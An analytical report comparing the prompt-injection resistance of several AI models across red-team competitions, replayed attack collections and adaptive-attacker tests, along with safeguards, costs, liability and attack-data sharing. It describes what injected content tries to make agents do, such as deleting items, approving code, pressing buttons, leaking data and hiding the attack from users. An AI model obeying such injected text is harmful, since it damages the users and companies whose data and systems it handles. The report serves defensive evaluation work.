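| OpenAI's indirect tests of GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red | Average over attempts | Simulated agent tasks | Off |
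| Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 4 Argon | 16 cooperating AI agents | Up to 320 per scenario | Simulated everyday tools | Off |

Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 in the competition and in 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in July. However, the competition counted every failed draft, while the July test used only attacks that had already worked on some model. The equal rates therefore do not show that Anthropic made no progress between the two models.

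The attacker's knowledge also affects the score. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which the attacker has never seen the user's conversation and needs one text that works in many conversations. Gray Swan's participants could tailor each attack to a conversation they could see, so the same model would probably have a lower attack success rate in Google's test.

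The security ranking of a set of models can reverse when the attacker changes. On Gray Swan's recorded attacks, Luna was the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models and Sol the strongest. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports from an August update that GPT-Red's average attack success rates were 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna may have failed to carry out some of GPT-Red's more complicated instructions, or training against GPT-Red may have made all three models similarly resistant to it, but the published averages aren't enough to tell which.

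In the unidentified test that ctsd relayed, the gap between GPT-6 Astra (8.5%) and Opus 5 (4.8%) is less than twofold, compared with tenfold between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 in July. The gap may be narrower because Astra is better than Sol, or because the tests differ.

Anthropic's strongest safeguards stopped every attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but the true failure rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings, and the same applies to prompt injection tests.

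### Open-weight and closed models

The competition showed no consistent difference in security between open-weight and closed models. Claude, GPT and Grok 4, all closed, resisted the replayed attacks best. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova 1 Premier, also closed, did worse than the open-weight Kimi K2, and attacks in the competition itself succeeded most often against Gemini. In May, Kimi K2.5, also open-weight, did better than two of the three closed models on LivePI.

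Open-weight models look much worse against a persistent adaptive attacker. In Google DeepMind's autumn test, the three open-weight models, including Kimi K3, each resisted attack in only 1% of scenarios after 320 attempts, compared with 66% for Gemini 4 Argon. But the closed Gemini 3.6 Flash did no better than those three, so closed weights alone don't protect a model.

Training an open-weight model against injections doesn't guarantee that it will resist them either. The replay collection includes 217 successful attacks that competition participants found against Meta's SecAlign 70B. Its developers had trained it on simple, fixed injections. The later SecPO results suggest that training it on stronger attacks would have helped more than closing the weights.

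### What could explain the differences

Most of the difference between developers in the competition results probably comes from how they trained their models. Safeguards outside the models can't explain it, because the organisers had asked for them to be off. Access to weights can't be the main reason either, because participants used a web page, didn't know which model they faced, and mostly wrote their attacks by hand. Such access should still make an attacker's work easier, because anyone can study a downloaded model and make unlimited attempts without a provider watching.

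Few developers could afford that training on OpenAI's scale. The company used about as much compute on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning for its recent products. Anthropic buys some of its attack capability from Gray Swan, whose automated attacker, Shade, combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. A smaller developer could hire similar help instead of building its own attacker, but it would still need staff who can turn the results into training.

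But money can't be the whole explanation, because Google is one of the richest companies in the industry and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst. Google had trained the Gemini 2.5 models against injections, but according to Google DeepMind (2025), those injections targeted sensitive information. Attackers in the competition also tried to make agents delete things, approve code and press buttons on a screen, so the training may have been too narrow. That would fit the model's especially poor results in computer use.

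Safeguards outside the model can remove large differences between models. In Anthropic's browser test, attackers with ten attempts per scenario broke Mythos 5 in 71 of 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with the company's "auto mode". Auto mode checks incoming text for likely injections and separately blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both checks. In coding, however, with only the check on incoming text, the number of Mythos 5 scenarios broken within 200 attempts rose from eight to 11 out of 40, even though the share of successful attempts fell slightly.

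Google has built defences around Gemini that use classifiers to detect injections, remove suspicious links, ask users for confirmation and show them security notices. Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't get these defences with the weights. A company that builds its own agent on a closed model may also lack protections that the model's developer includes only in its finished product.

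### Who can prevent the harm and who suffers it

Model developers are in the best position to prevent attacks cheaply, because they can spread the cost of training over all their customers. But they usually don't suffer the direct loss. The data at risk in the Copilot case belonged to Microsoft's customers, and the altered Cline tool ran on users' own computers. A developer mainly risks its reputation and future sales. That gives it a strong reason to invest only if buyers can tell a resistant model from a weak one, which is hard when most scores aren't comparable.

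The laws that apply to large developers don't fill this gap. Anthropic's system card lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the regimes the company has to comply with. Both focus on catastrophic or systemic risks, so they offer little to a small firm whose assistant has leaked one contract.

The company that builds an agent decides what the agent can read and do, and most of the 2026 guidance is for that company. This guidance includes the Frontier Model Forum's rule about withholding private data, untrusted content or outside communication, and Fogel's advice on live monitoring and short-lived credentials. The organisers of Gray Swan's competition call for designs that keep untrusted text away from the agent's control flow, because one attack template worked against so many models. Their report has co-authors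 from the British and American government institutes, but it isn't official policy.

Companies can afford some of these measures much more easily than others. Removing an unnecessary permission costs almost nothing, but writing and maintaining policies for hundreds of tools takes staff that a small firm may not have. A better model costs more on every task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a task in which an agent reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000 costs 20 cents. If a weaker model cost 2 cents per task, and one task in 100,000 contained an injection, the company would pay an extra $18,000 for each injection its agent encountered. Few companies would pay that for security alone, but many would if the model also did better work.

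A more capable model also isn't reliably more resistant to prompt injection. Mythos 5, for example, had poor browser results without safeguards. A builder therefore has to test the particular kind of agent it plans to run.

Users have the least control. They can choose a product, limit what they connect to it and read confirmation requests, all of which developers ask them to do. The concealment results show that these precautions may help little. Users of Opus 4.5 would have been more likely than users of Gemini 2.5 Pro to notice something wrong in the agent's reply, but only after the damage was done. Full logs of the agent's actions would reveal more, but the organisers point out that these are usually too long for people to inspect.

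### Who gets the attack data

Successful attacks are valuable training material, and Gray Swan's organisers did not share them equally. They gave each participating developer all the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight models. The British and American institutes received the whole collection. The public got 95 attacks on Qwen, about 1% of the successful attacks, and none of the 95 worked on any closed model.

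This was probably the safer choice. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, so publishing them would have helped criminals attack models across the industry, including downloaded models that nobody can update remotely. But it also gave developers with strong defences more material to improve them, while outsiders received attacks that their strongest competitors already resisted.

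Other releases spread protection more widely. The organisers published their test environments and offer to run other people's models against the full collection on request, so a small developer can find out how weak its model is even if it can't see every attack. SecPO went further and released its training injections and defended models. One of those models roughly matched GPT-5.5 against an adaptive attacker, so a determined small team can now catch up with a large developer on at least some tests.

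### Whether the gap is closing

Google seems to have caught up considerably. The replayed attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the collection included 344 attacks developed on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even if all 344 worked again, at least 37% of the others must have worked on the older model, so most of the improvement is real.

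The July test shows the opposite for Anthropic and OpenAI. An attacker with 15 attempts was nearly four times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.5 as against Opus 4.8. For their successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, the ratio was ten. The attack success rate fell by almost two-thirds between Anthropic's two models but hardly changed between OpenAI's, even though GPT-Red had helped train the newer one. GPT-6 may have changed this, but no published test that uses the same attacks on every model under known conditions appears to include it.

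The evidence on open-weight models is mixed. Kimi K2.5 came second on LivePI in May, which suggests that some open-weight developers are catching up, and SecPO shows that others could do so cheaply. But Kimi K3 failed Google DeepMind's test almost completely, which suggests that this progress may not hold up against a determined attacker. The two Kimi results come from different tests and model versions, so they don't establish a trend.

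Gray Swan's organisers hope to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. New scenarios stop developers from training for the test, but they mean that results from different rounds can't be compared directly. If the organisers kept a few older models in each round, they could tell whether a lower attack success rate came from better defences or from harder scenarios.
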